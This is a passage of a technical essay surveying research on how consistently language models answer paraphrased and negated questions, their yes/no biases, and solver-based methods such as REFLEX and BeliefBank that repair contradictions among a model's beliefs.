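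C3 measures how much a change of context changes a model's answers, but not how much they vary when the context stays the same. Suppose a model names one city half the time and another city the other half, with or without an added sentence. The two sets of answers then have the same distribution, so C3 should be close to 1 even though the model has no settled answer. Someone interested in belief would also want to know how much the answers vary within a single context.

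None of these measures can show that an answer is true. ParaRel's simplest baseline always gives the most common answer for the relation, whatever the subject of the sentence, so it is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in real models, whose answers to a cluster of statistics questions were mostly wrong but barely changed when the context did. They attribute this to shared misconceptions.

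*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question all have the same meaning as the first. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and these are the errors a consistency check is least able to catch.

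When a model repeats the same error each time it is asked, asking it whether its answer is true detects the error a little better than measuring how much its answers vary. On science questions, the variation measure had an AUC of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B when the errors were unstable and 0.46 when they were stable. This drop is partly built in, since the researchers selected the stable errors for not varying. P(True), which comes from asking the model whether its answer is true, fell from 0.76 to 0.63, so it still gave a weak signal on stable errors.

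### Asking the opposite question

A model that answers "yes" to every question passes every paraphrase test. Asking about the opposite claim detects this problem. If a token can only be red or blue, a model that answers "yes" to "The token is red" should not also answer "yes" to "The token is blue". Hofweber and colleagues' formula for the strength of a belief allows a model to lean towards "yes" on both a claim and its negation, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

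In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested it with stated probabilities. Their interest was in simulations of public opinion, in which each model plays a participant who hears what others think and then updates. In one test, a sealed box contains a single token that is either red or blue. The model reads that it currently gives "red" a probability of 0.25 and that four other participants give it 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. It then states its new probability for "red". In a separate request, the claim becomes "The token is blue" and every probability *p* in the prompt becomes 1 − *p*. The information is the same, so the two answers, *q*₀ and *q*₁, should add up to 1. Imel and Qi define the discrepancy as

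δ = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1.

The experiment used 24 puzzles of this kind and three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The average size of the discrepancy was two to ten times the change that a paraphrase produced, and it exceeded that change for every model, whether or not the prompt included evidence that settled the question. When Qwen was given the evidence, its 80 repeated answers to each request were identical, so random variation cannot explain its discrepancy in that case.

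The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the opposite request changes five numbers as well as the claim, while the paraphrase changes only a few words. The failures were also uneven, since about three quarters of Qwen's and Llama's pairs added up to exactly 1 when the evidence was visible. Still, a researcher who had tested only paraphrases would have seriously underestimated how much these answers depended on how the claim was put.

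Difficulty with the word "not" explains only part of the discrepancy, because the opposite claims in the main test were affirmative ("blue" instead of "not red"). Replacing them with explicit negations increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama and reduced it for Gemma.

Imel and Qi also tested 48 claims from real fact-checks, using only Qwen. Its two probabilities added up to 1.19 on average. The average was 1.35 for claims that fact-checkers had found true and 1.02 for claims they had found false. An average near 1 doesn't prove consistency, because sums that are too high can cancel out sums that are too low. This happened with the false claims, where the individual sums missed 1 by 0.29 on average.

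The same problem arises with plain yes/no answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences to judge. In one, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The opposite version replaces "true" with "false", which changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

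Ordinary accuracy can hide a fixed preference for one answer, so Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and used the lower figure as the model's score. A model that always says "yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Some models favoured "yes" and others favoured "no". The researchers switched off written reasoning where they could, so the scores describe immediate answers. Systems usually obtain a yes-score from an immediate answer too.

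Accuracy depended heavily on how the question expressed the negative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Random guessing would score around 50%, so scores this low suggest that the models consistently interpreted the question another way. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that she left?" often invites a "yes" from someone who thinks she left. Most of Sonnet's answers were right under that reading. A self-query that uses "Is it false that...?" avoids the ambiguity.

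### What pulls a model towards "yes" or "no"

Contradictory answers to opposite questions show that something other than the claim affects the answer, but they don't show what that is. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the possible causes, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, and 1.35 million trials. In a typical pair of prompts, the model reads a story and is asked either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action, with each question in a new conversation.

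A model could answer "yes" to such a question without having a view about the action. It might favour the word itself, whichever option the prompt lists first (usually "yes", as in "Answer ONLY with yes or no"), or agreement with whatever the question proposes.

Huang begins by separating the model's stance from its bias. For a factual claim, let *p*₊ be the probability of supporting the claim when "yes" supports it, and *p*₋ the probability of supporting it when "no" does. Then

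*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

The stance *z* runs from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). The bias *b* is positive if the model favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no".

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is it true?" 90% of the time and "yes" to "Is it false?" 60% of the time. It then answers "no" to the second question, which supports the claim, 40% of the time. So *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.4, which gives *z* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5. The model leans towards accepting the claim, but much less than you would expect from the 90%. On a scale from 0 to 1, *z* becomes 0.65. The bias *b* is the same quantity as Imel and Qi's discrepancy, since 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 is also 0.5.

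Huang also reversed the order of the options, asking for "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Reversing the order doesn't change a preference for a word, but it makes a preference for a position favor the other word. Half the sum of the biases measured in the two orders is therefore the preference for the word, and half the difference is the preference for the position.

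Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total bias, −0.91 with "yes" listed first. It answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Its tendency to answer "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its tendency to choose whichever option came last accounted for −0.21. When "no" came first, the two tendencies partly cancelled out, and these figures imply a bias of −0.49, so swapping the two words in the instructions would have removed almost half of the apparent bias.

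A yes/no question cannot distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to affirm. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang also varied which letter meant "yes", which option came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Averaging over all the versions cancels any preference for a letter or a position. Huang calls the remaining tendency to choose whichever letter affirms the question "verdict attachment".

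| Model, without reasoning | Total yes/no bias | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes/no test, even after balancing the order of the options, but when the answers were letters it had the strongest bias towards affirming of any configuration. Sonnet 4.5 looks far more biased in the yes/no test, but its bias nearly disappears when letters replace "yes" and "no". Sonnet would therefore fail a balanced flip test, which asks opposite questions and reverses the options, while Luna would pass.

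Huang concludes that Luna's preference for affirming is present all along and that the flip test cannot detect it. But that preference should also produce extra yeses when the answer is a word, and yes/no self-queries seem roughly unbiased. Perhaps an aversion to the word "yes" happens to cancel the preference, or perhaps the preference appears only when the model has to answer with a code. Either way, a team that checked Luna with yes/no questions and then switched to lettered options would introduce a large bias that its check had missed.

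The result also depends on how Huang wrote the opposite questions. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of only changing "approve" to "oppose", Luna's tendency to affirm dropped to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The +0.42 figure is therefore specific to the approve/oppose format, though it appeared with several other sets of labels.

### From moral questions to factual ones

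Biases like these are easier to find in moral dilemmas. Huang's dilemmas are well-known hard cases, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a model may have no firm position on many of them. By definition, the sizes of *z* and *b* can't add up to more than 1, so a model with a stance of 0.95 can have a bias of at most 0.05, however susceptible it is.

Huang models this with the formula

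*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*)/*s*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's stance, measured separately on a rating scale, is θ. The pull of the wording is *m*, and *s* is small for a model that switches sharply from one answer to the other as its stance changes. Take an illustrative model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3. On a dilemma where θ = 0, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, so the bias is 0.32. Where θ = 0.9, they are 0.98 and 0.91, and the bias is only 0.06. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the answer mainly when the model is undecided.

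If facts work the same way, wording should hardly matter for "A rabbit is an animal" but matter a great deal for a premise the model is unsure about. That would be a problem for a system like Entailer, because the result of the self-query makes a difference for premises near its cut-off of 0.5.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found much the same pattern on factual questions in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models the same questions in two formats, one that called for a "yes" or "no" and one that offered a choice between two statements corresponding to those answers. Since the underlying question is the same, the format must be responsible if a model rejects more claims in the yes/no version.

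The researchers had already sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, believed a wrong one, or said it didn't know. Where the model didn't know, the extra pull towards "no" appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The pull was weaker where the model had an answer, right or wrong. Song and colleagues describe "no" as a shortcut that models take when they lack the knowledge to answer. In self-querying, a low yes-score may therefore indicate ignorance instead of disbelief.

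GPT-4o showed a stronger bias than the much smaller Mistral 7B, so larger models are not necessarily less biased. Training may matter more than size. In *Represented but misread* (2026), two base models, which are text predictors not yet trained to be assistants, answered "False" to almost every negated statement about geography, whether or not it was true.

People who answer surveys tend to err in the other direction, agreeing with statements more often than their views justify, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency on nine tasks that involved classifying legal texts. The neutral form of the question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. The other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether it didn't agree, and whether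 it disagreed.

In English, replacing the neutral question with "Is this clause valid?" increased the number of answers against the first option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. The wording also changed the answers in German and Polish, but without a clear pattern.

The published counts do not fully support this conclusion. A bias towards "no" should produce too many "no" answers to both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". Across 3,394 English items, Gemma 2 27B answered "yes" to 2,557 questions about agreeing (75%) and 1,789 about disagreeing (53%). These percentages add up to 128%, so *b* is +0.28, a bias towards "yes". The same calculation gives between +0.20 and +0.30 for three of the other models and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

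Braun reaches the opposite result for the disagreement question by comparing the number of noes with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral form. But a "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" supports the first option, "valid". In English, all five models chose the first option less often in every yes/no form than in the neutral one. A preference for the option listed first in the neutral question could also produce this. Song and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of a tendency to answer "no" to factual questions, because they compared questions whose correct answer was "yes" with questions whose correct answer was "no" in both formats. Hasan and colleagues found that the direction differs between models, which is another reason not to apply a standard correction.

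### Ways to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask both ways and average. Imel and Qi combine the two probabilities as

*R* = (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁)/2.

For the model that answers "yes" 90% and 60% of the time, this gives (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, the same as the rescaled stance. Unless the two separate answers agree, the squared error of *R* is lower than their average squared error by exactly δ²/4. If the claim is true, the separate squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185, and the squared error of *R* is about 0.12.

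Despite the guarantee, averaging can be less accurate than using the better wording alone. In the example, "Is it true?" on its own had an error of only 0.01, so averaging made the better answer worse. When Imel and Qi fed the averaged answers back into their simulations for five rounds, averaging lowered the mean error of all three models, but only Gemma did better than it had with the better of the two wordings. Averaging is still a sensible precaution, since nobody knows in advance which wording will be better. It requires twice as many queries, and it produces consistent numbers even when the model's answers conflict, so it makes sense to report the discrepancy along with the average. A score of 0.65 from two answers that agree is better evidence of a moderate belief than a score of 0.65 from 0.9 and 0.4.

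Reminding the model that the probabilities of two exhaustive alternatives must add up to 1 was less reliable. It made Gemma more consistent but increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when the prompt contained no evidence.

Changing the answer options can help. Song and colleagues found that offering "(A) Yes (B) No" instead of asking for the word itself reduced the excess of noes in most cases, except with Mistral. Luna's behaviour with letters suggests that this may replace one bias with another. Song and colleagues also let the model say that it couldn't answer, which removed many unfounded noes. Where GPT-4o lacked the knowledge and the correct answer was "yes", 62% of its noes became "unanswerable", compared with 34% of its yeses. But the option also removed correct answers. On questions whose answers Qwen2.5-7B had previously shown it knew, 60% of its correct noes became "unanswerable".

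Reasoning before answering has had opposite effects in different studies. In the 2024 models that Song and colleagues tested, it usually increased the pull towards "no". In the newer models that Huang tested, it moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's pull towards affirming from +0.42 to +0.22. Luna's total yes/no bias stayed almost the same, so the flip test didn't detect this improvement, and it hadn't detected the original problem either. A model may also write no reasoning even when reasoning is turned on, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 99% of trials at the low setting.

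A graded scale avoids "yes" and "no". Huang asked how acceptable each action was in 24 ways, varying the range of the scale, which end meant "acceptable", the wording, and whether the question was about the action or its alternative. The stances typically differed between forms by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the yes/no biases reached 0.9. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a spread and the second a difference. For a factual claim, the equivalent of a graded scale is a stated probability, and Imel and Qi found their discrepancies in answers of that kind. A numeric answer removes the bias toward "yes" or "no", but it may still depend on whether the question presents the claim or its opposite, so a graded scale also needs both versions of the question.

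Huang's last method let the model answer in its own words. Huang described the two courses of action in the prompt and asked what the model would do, and two judge models each recorded which one it had chosen. Both judges recorded a clear choice for 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. The recorded stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings on the graded scale, and also with the stances calculated from balanced yes/no questions.

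This agreement is good evidence of a stable preference, at least for these dilemmas. The method is harder to apply to a premise such as "Metals conduct electricity", because the reply to an open question like "What happens when you connect a metal rod to a battery?" may never mention whether metals in general conduct. Estimating how strongly the model leans one way would also take many replies, which may be more than the check is worth for a system that checks several premises in each of six proofs.

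## What happens when a model accepts claims that contradict each other?

Checking claims one at a time cannot reveal that two answers conflict. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner et al.) gives the example of a model that is asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth. It answers "yes" to both, with more confidence about spiders. Choosing the claim with the higher confidence therefore gives the wrong answer to the question of which animal gives live birth.

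The model also accepted that spiders do not give live birth. It supported the answer about giraffes by writing that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. It supported the answer about spiders by writing that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. Taken together, its answers point towards the giraffe. Kassner and colleagues built a system called REFLEX to use this kind of evidence.

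### Finding the cheapest repair

REFLEX uses Entailer to write and score premises. Instead of looking for the best proof of each answer separately, it puts the claims about every answer into one network, which its developers call a belief graph, and judges them all at once. The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn each possible answer into a claim, and self-query it to get a verdict (true or false) and a confidence.
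2. Write the negation of the claim, query that as well, and add a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
3. Write premises that would entail the claim, score the inference, and add the rule that if the premises are true, so is the claim.
4. Repeat this for the new claims, down to a depth of five levels.
5. Add a rule that at least one possible answer must be true, which nothing can override, and a weaker rule that no more than one should be.
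6. Give each verdict and each of the other rules a cost for overriding it, and find the assignment of true and false to all the claims that has the lowest total cost.
7. Throw away any rule that this assignment breaks, and take the answer from the graph that remains.

A constraint solver, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, carries out step 6. It minimizes

total cost = sum of the costs of the reversed verdicts + sum of the costs of the broken rules.

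Here is a small version of the giraffe graph with illustrative costs. Suppose the model accepts all five claims.

| Claim | Cost of rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Giraffes give live birth | 0.60 |
| Spiders give live birth | 0.70 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | 0.50 |
| Mammals give live birth | 0.90 |
| A giraffe is a mammal | 0.95 |

Breaking the inference from the two claims about mammals to the claim about giraffes costs 0.90. Accepting both a claim and its negation costs 1.10, and accepting two answers costs 0.98. The solver can then compare different ways of dealing with the conflict:

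| Change | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 1.10 + 0.98 = 2.08 |
| Reject "Spiders give live birth" | 0.70 |
| Reject "Spiders do not give live birth" and accept two answers | 0.50 + 0.98 = 1.48 |
| Reject "Spiders do not give live birth" and "Giraffes give live birth", and break the inference about giraffes | 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 2.00 |

Rejecting the claim that spiders give live birth resolves the contradiction with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for rejecting it is larger than the penalty for rejecting either of the two claims it conflicts with, but keeping it would mean rejecting both.

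The premises about mammals can also change which answer the solver rejects. Suppose the model had never considered the negation, so only the two answers conflicted. Without the mammal premises, the solver would reject the giraffe, for a penalty of 0.60, and keep the spider. With them, rejecting the giraffe would also break the inference, raising the total penalty to 1.50, so the solver would reject the spider instead, for a penalty of 0.70.

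Entailer's confidence scores cluster near 0 and 1, so REFLEX rescales them to set the penalties for resolving a contradiction. Reversing a verdict with confidence *s* carries a penalty of *e*^(9(*s* − 1)), which is 0.91 at a confidence of 0.99 and only 0.41 at 0.90. The penalty for breaking an inference falls much more steeply, from 0.71 at 0.99 to 0.03 at 0.90, so an inference scored at 0.90 has almost no influence. Kassner and colleagues chose these settings by trying them on a separate set of questions.

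REFLEX ignores the rule linking a claim to its negation when their scores differ by 0.3 or less, because its developers take a small difference as a sign of uncertainty. That is reasonable for scores of 0.55 and 0.45. But if REFLEX compares yes-scores, it also ignores the rule when a model gives 0.95 to both a claim and its negation, which is one of the clearest contradictions a self-query can reveal.

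### Where earlier systems got their rules

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) had already combined a language model with a constraint solver. The system stored the model's yes/no answers about 85 animals and plants and checked them against 2,612 rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". In one case, the model accepted that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

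The solver raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5% to 96.0%, and the F1 score for accuracy from 69.3% to 85.8%. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks because the researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels from the rules, so answers that obeyed the rules were likely to match the labels. The model also recognized about 98% of the true claims, and its mistakes were mostly the many false claims it accepted, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". Rules about what cannot be true together are well suited to removing those.

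A solver can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also accepted that rats have tails and catch mice, and BeliefBank had weak rules that inferred an animal from such features. The penalties for breaking these rules added up, so the assignment with the lowest total penalty classified the rat as a cat.

BeliefBank's main limitation was that people had to collect the rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which replaced the rules with a second model trained to predict whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. For example, a question-answering model may give Tbilisi as its most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects that the two answers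 conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised one model's F1 score from 83.1% to 91.4%, while hand-written rules raised it only to 86.2%. The second model may therefore have contributed knowledge as well as logic, in which case the corrected answers reflect the judgments of both models. ConCoRD also works only with answers to questions that someone has already asked, and does not have the model write further premises. Because it compares answers in pairs, it cannot represent an inference that needs two premises together.

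Maieutic prompting, from Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, does generate new claims. Asked whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, GPT-3 has to write an explanation for "true" and another for "false", such as that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. It then judges each explanation *E* and its negation. If it does not give them opposite verdicts, it writes explanations of the explanation, and the system drops any branch that never reaches a claim on which the verdicts are opposite. The weight of a claim is

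*w* = (*p*(true | *E*) − *p*(true | not *E*)) / (*p*(true | *E*) + *p*(true | not *E*)).

The method gives a claim a weight of 0.64 if the model answers "true" to the claim with probability 0.9 and to its negation with probability 0.2. On three sets of true/false questions, the method raised GPT-3's accuracy from 58.1% to 72.5%, from 54.1% to 69.5%, and from 60.3% to 85.2%.

The method never prompts GPT-3 to judge whether a rule holds, for example that the fact about Star Trek is a reason to say that Kirk is not in Star Wars. One version infers this from how much more likely GPT-3 is to write the explanation after "false" than after "true". The main experiments use a small separate model instead. Either way, the solver may enforce a rule that GPT-3 would label false if prompted with it. REFLEX checks the rules by prompting the same model that supplies the claims.

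### What REFLEX achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions, building graphs with an average of more than 350 nodes per question. To measure consistency, they took every rule whose premises the system accepted and calculated how often it also accepted the conclusion. A model that accepts the premises of 100 rules but rejects 13 of the conclusions is 87% consistent.

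| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, largely as expected, because the solver is designed to avoid breaking the rules that the measure counts. Accuracy is a more independent test. Resolving the contradictions could have made the answers less accurate, as it did in the rat example, but overall accuracy barely changed. The largest change, on OBQA, was equivalent to five questions.

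The rules about negations contributed most to the gain in consistency. On a separate set of EntailmentBank questions, the full system raised consistency from 87.5% to 96.1%. It reached 90.4% without the negation rules, compared with 93.8% without the rules linking premises to conclusions and 95.8% without the rule about choosing one answer. In many of the contradictions, the model may therefore have given the same verdict on a claim and its negation. Models do this partly because of how a question is worded, so such a contradiction is weak evidence that a model holds two conflicting views about the world.

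Repairing a contradiction can correct a mistake or introduce one. The model accepted that heating ice makes it melt and that melting results in a puddle, but rejected "Heating ice will leave a puddle." The solver correctly reversed that rejection. On another question, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide freshwater. But it was confident in two false claims, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater, so the solver reversed the correct rejection to make it consistent with them.

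Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, a confident false belief survived, and in about 30%, the graph lacked a rule it needed. For example, when REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive losing a lung, the graph did not include the fact that people have two.

### Do newer models contradict themselves less?

Entailer dates from 2022, and stronger models may be better at noticing conflicts, at least when all the claims are in the same prompt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) put contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places into one prompt, and asked models to work out how two of the places were related or to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15% of 380 prompts, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in 99%. When a model is asked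 about its claims in separate contexts, it can't see its other answers, so even one that spots nearly every contradiction within a prompt may still contradict itself across two conversations.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested open models on that kind of task. Its 390 case files contain facts and rules about matters such as scheduling and access control, and each file comes with five to eight related questions. For every question, the model had to say whether the file entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open. A solver then checked whether all the answers for a case could be true together with the file. They could in 56% of cases without correction, and in 94% when the solver identified the conflicting answers and the model revised them.

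A model could become perfectly consistent by answering "unknown" every time, because that answer makes no claim that could be contradicted. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. But a model can fail their test without holding contradictory beliefs. The prompt supplies all the facts, so a contradiction may only show that the model reasoned badly about them.

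*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested what base models with up to 14 billion parameters had learned from their training text. The results are less favourable, but hard to interpret. The test measured the plausibility the models assigned to certain next words, adjusted for how many other words would also fit, rather than asking yes/no questions. A word that fits after "A golden retriever is a" should not also fit after "A golden retriever is not a". Depending on the model, only 16% to 23% of examples satisfied this kind of rule better than chance.

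Another test assumes that if "dog" is a plausible way to finish the sentence about the golden retriever, "mammal" should be too, because all dogs are mammals. Larger models did worse on this test. The share of examples that passed fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2% for the largest one tested. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason less well. Another possible explanation is that people usually call a golden retriever a dog, so a model that has learned how people write should assign "mammal" a lower probability, even if it would answer that the sentence is true. A yes/no question about the mammal claim would avoid this problem but bring back the biases that affect yes/no answers.

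### Who holds the repaired beliefs?

REFLEX changes nothing inside the language model. If the solver rejects the claim that spiders give live birth, the model will still answer "yes" when asked the original question again. Under the operational definition, the model still believes the claim, although the combination of model and solver does not. Kassner and colleagues describe the repaired graph as a faithful explanation of the overall system's answer, because the system takes its answer from the graph. They make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

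People who rely on the system's answers need the repaired graph because it contains the reasons that determined those answers. But it could mislead someone studying the model by making the model's beliefs about biology look more consistent than they are. That reader needs the graph from before the repair, which still contains the conflicts the solver removed and so shows how unsettled the model's answers were.

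Other methods do change what the model answers, at least temporarily. BeliefBank could also place earlier answers in the prompt when it asked a new question. Its model wrongly said that swallows have gills, but gave the right answer when the prompt included "Swallows are not fish". When the prompt included the false statement "A poodle is not a mammal", however, the model no longer accepted that a poodle is a dog. The system of Salla and colleagues shows the model its conflicting answers and has it propose a revision. In both cases the model itself produces the new answer, but that answer depends on the text in the prompt, so the model may give its old answer again in a new conversation.

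A lasting change requires training. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trained models to give probabilities that fit a set of facts and rules. These models were more consistent than ones that relied on an external solver, and the improvement extended to similar facts outside the training data. Asking the trained model again in a fresh context should return the revised answer, so it makes sense to say the model holds the belief. However, the rules came from outside the model, and the same training would just as easily make a model consistent with a false rule.

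### How many other claims a belief survives

Two beliefs can have the same score and still differ in how well they fit with the rest of what a model accepts. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo then looks more fragile, although its score doesn't reflect this. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference, based on a philosophical theory that a belief should remain probable given anything else the believer does not reject.

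For a believed claim *P*, the graded stability is

γ(*P*) = (number of other claims *x* not rejected by the model for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other claims not rejected by the model).

The stability of a claim *P* is the share of other claims, among those the model does not reject, that leave *P* above the threshold for belief, *t*. A claim *x* counts toward this share if Pr(*P* | *x*), the probability of *P* given *x*, is above *t*. If the model does not reject 1,212 other claims, and *P* stays above the threshold given each of 970 of them, its stability is 0.80. The measure describes the model's beliefs before any repair, whereas a constraint solver can change the verdicts.

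Dies and colleagues estimated these quantities from the model's hidden states, without asking it questions. Using labelled examples, they trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples concerned invented things, like the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The model counts as believing a claim that the probe classifies as true, and as suspending judgment on one it classifies as neither. A second probe estimates Pr(*P* | *x*) from the hidden states for a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*." The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, so a belief can pass the test with a probability well below one half.

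Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and calculated each model's average stability in three domains. The median across models was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the diseases that drugs treat, and 0.74 for the definitions of words. The exact values depend on the method, as another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but gave scores closer to 1.

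A belief's probability when considered alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with medians from 39% to 47% across the three domains. After adjusting for this probability, the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models. Features of the facts themselves could explain this overlap, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from testing every model with the same statements and probing method.

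A harder problem is that the measure gives all the other claims equal weight, although most have nothing to do with *P*. In the city data, a model suspended judgment on nearly half of the claims it did not reject, typically claims about invented places. Whether Norminsk is in Jamoates has no bearing on whether Surat is in India, so learning one should leave the probability of the other unchanged. If the estimate falls anyway, the extra words have most likely disturbed the hidden states or the probe's reading of them. A low score may then show sensitivity to irrelevant text rather than a conflict like the one about Oslo.

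Dies and colleagues checked whether the scores were related to the models' behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and asked the model whether each was true or false. They then challenged the answer three times with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed after each challenge. They kept only pairs for which the model's first answers agreed with the probe.

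On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The effects were small and uncertain, with only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals entirely above zero and one entirely below. The measure of movement also counts rises and falls in confidence alike, so a belief that moved a lot did not necessarily weaken. Still, stability was calculated without using the models' answers, so even a modest relationship suggests that the probes detected something that affects behaviour.

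High stability is not always desirable. The challenges contained no evidence, so a model had no good reason to change its answer. But if the model were given a real correction, a false belief would be hardest to correct when it was consistent with everything else the model accepted.

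## Is a model's check of a claim more reliable than the claim?

Entailer and REFLEX have a model write many claims and keep those that the same model accepts. This helps only if the model is better at judging claims than at writing them.

A model's check should sometimes be more reliable than the claim. Solving an equation can take several steps, while checking a proposed solution may take a single substitution. Similarly, people often fail to recall a name that they would recognize on a list. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) suggest that the response format widens this difference for language models. A check requires choosing between two words, while an answer requires producing the right sequence of tokens from an enormous number of possibilities.

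However, a model's answer and its check both depend on the same training, so a model that has learned a misconception will probably state it and then confirm it. Many premises also lack an easy test like substituting a solution into an equation. To judge "Metals conduct electricity", for example, a model has to use much the same knowledge that it used to write the sentence.

### P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had models answer questions and then judge the answers. Their prompt repeated the question, gave the model's answer as the "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) was the probability the model assigned to (A). They used base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming.

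The largest model was well calibrated when it judged right and wrong options from existing multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples corrected much of the miscalibration but did less to help the model rank right answers above wrong ones, so they seem mainly to have taught it how to use the probability scale. Its own answers may be harder to judge because a model's wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

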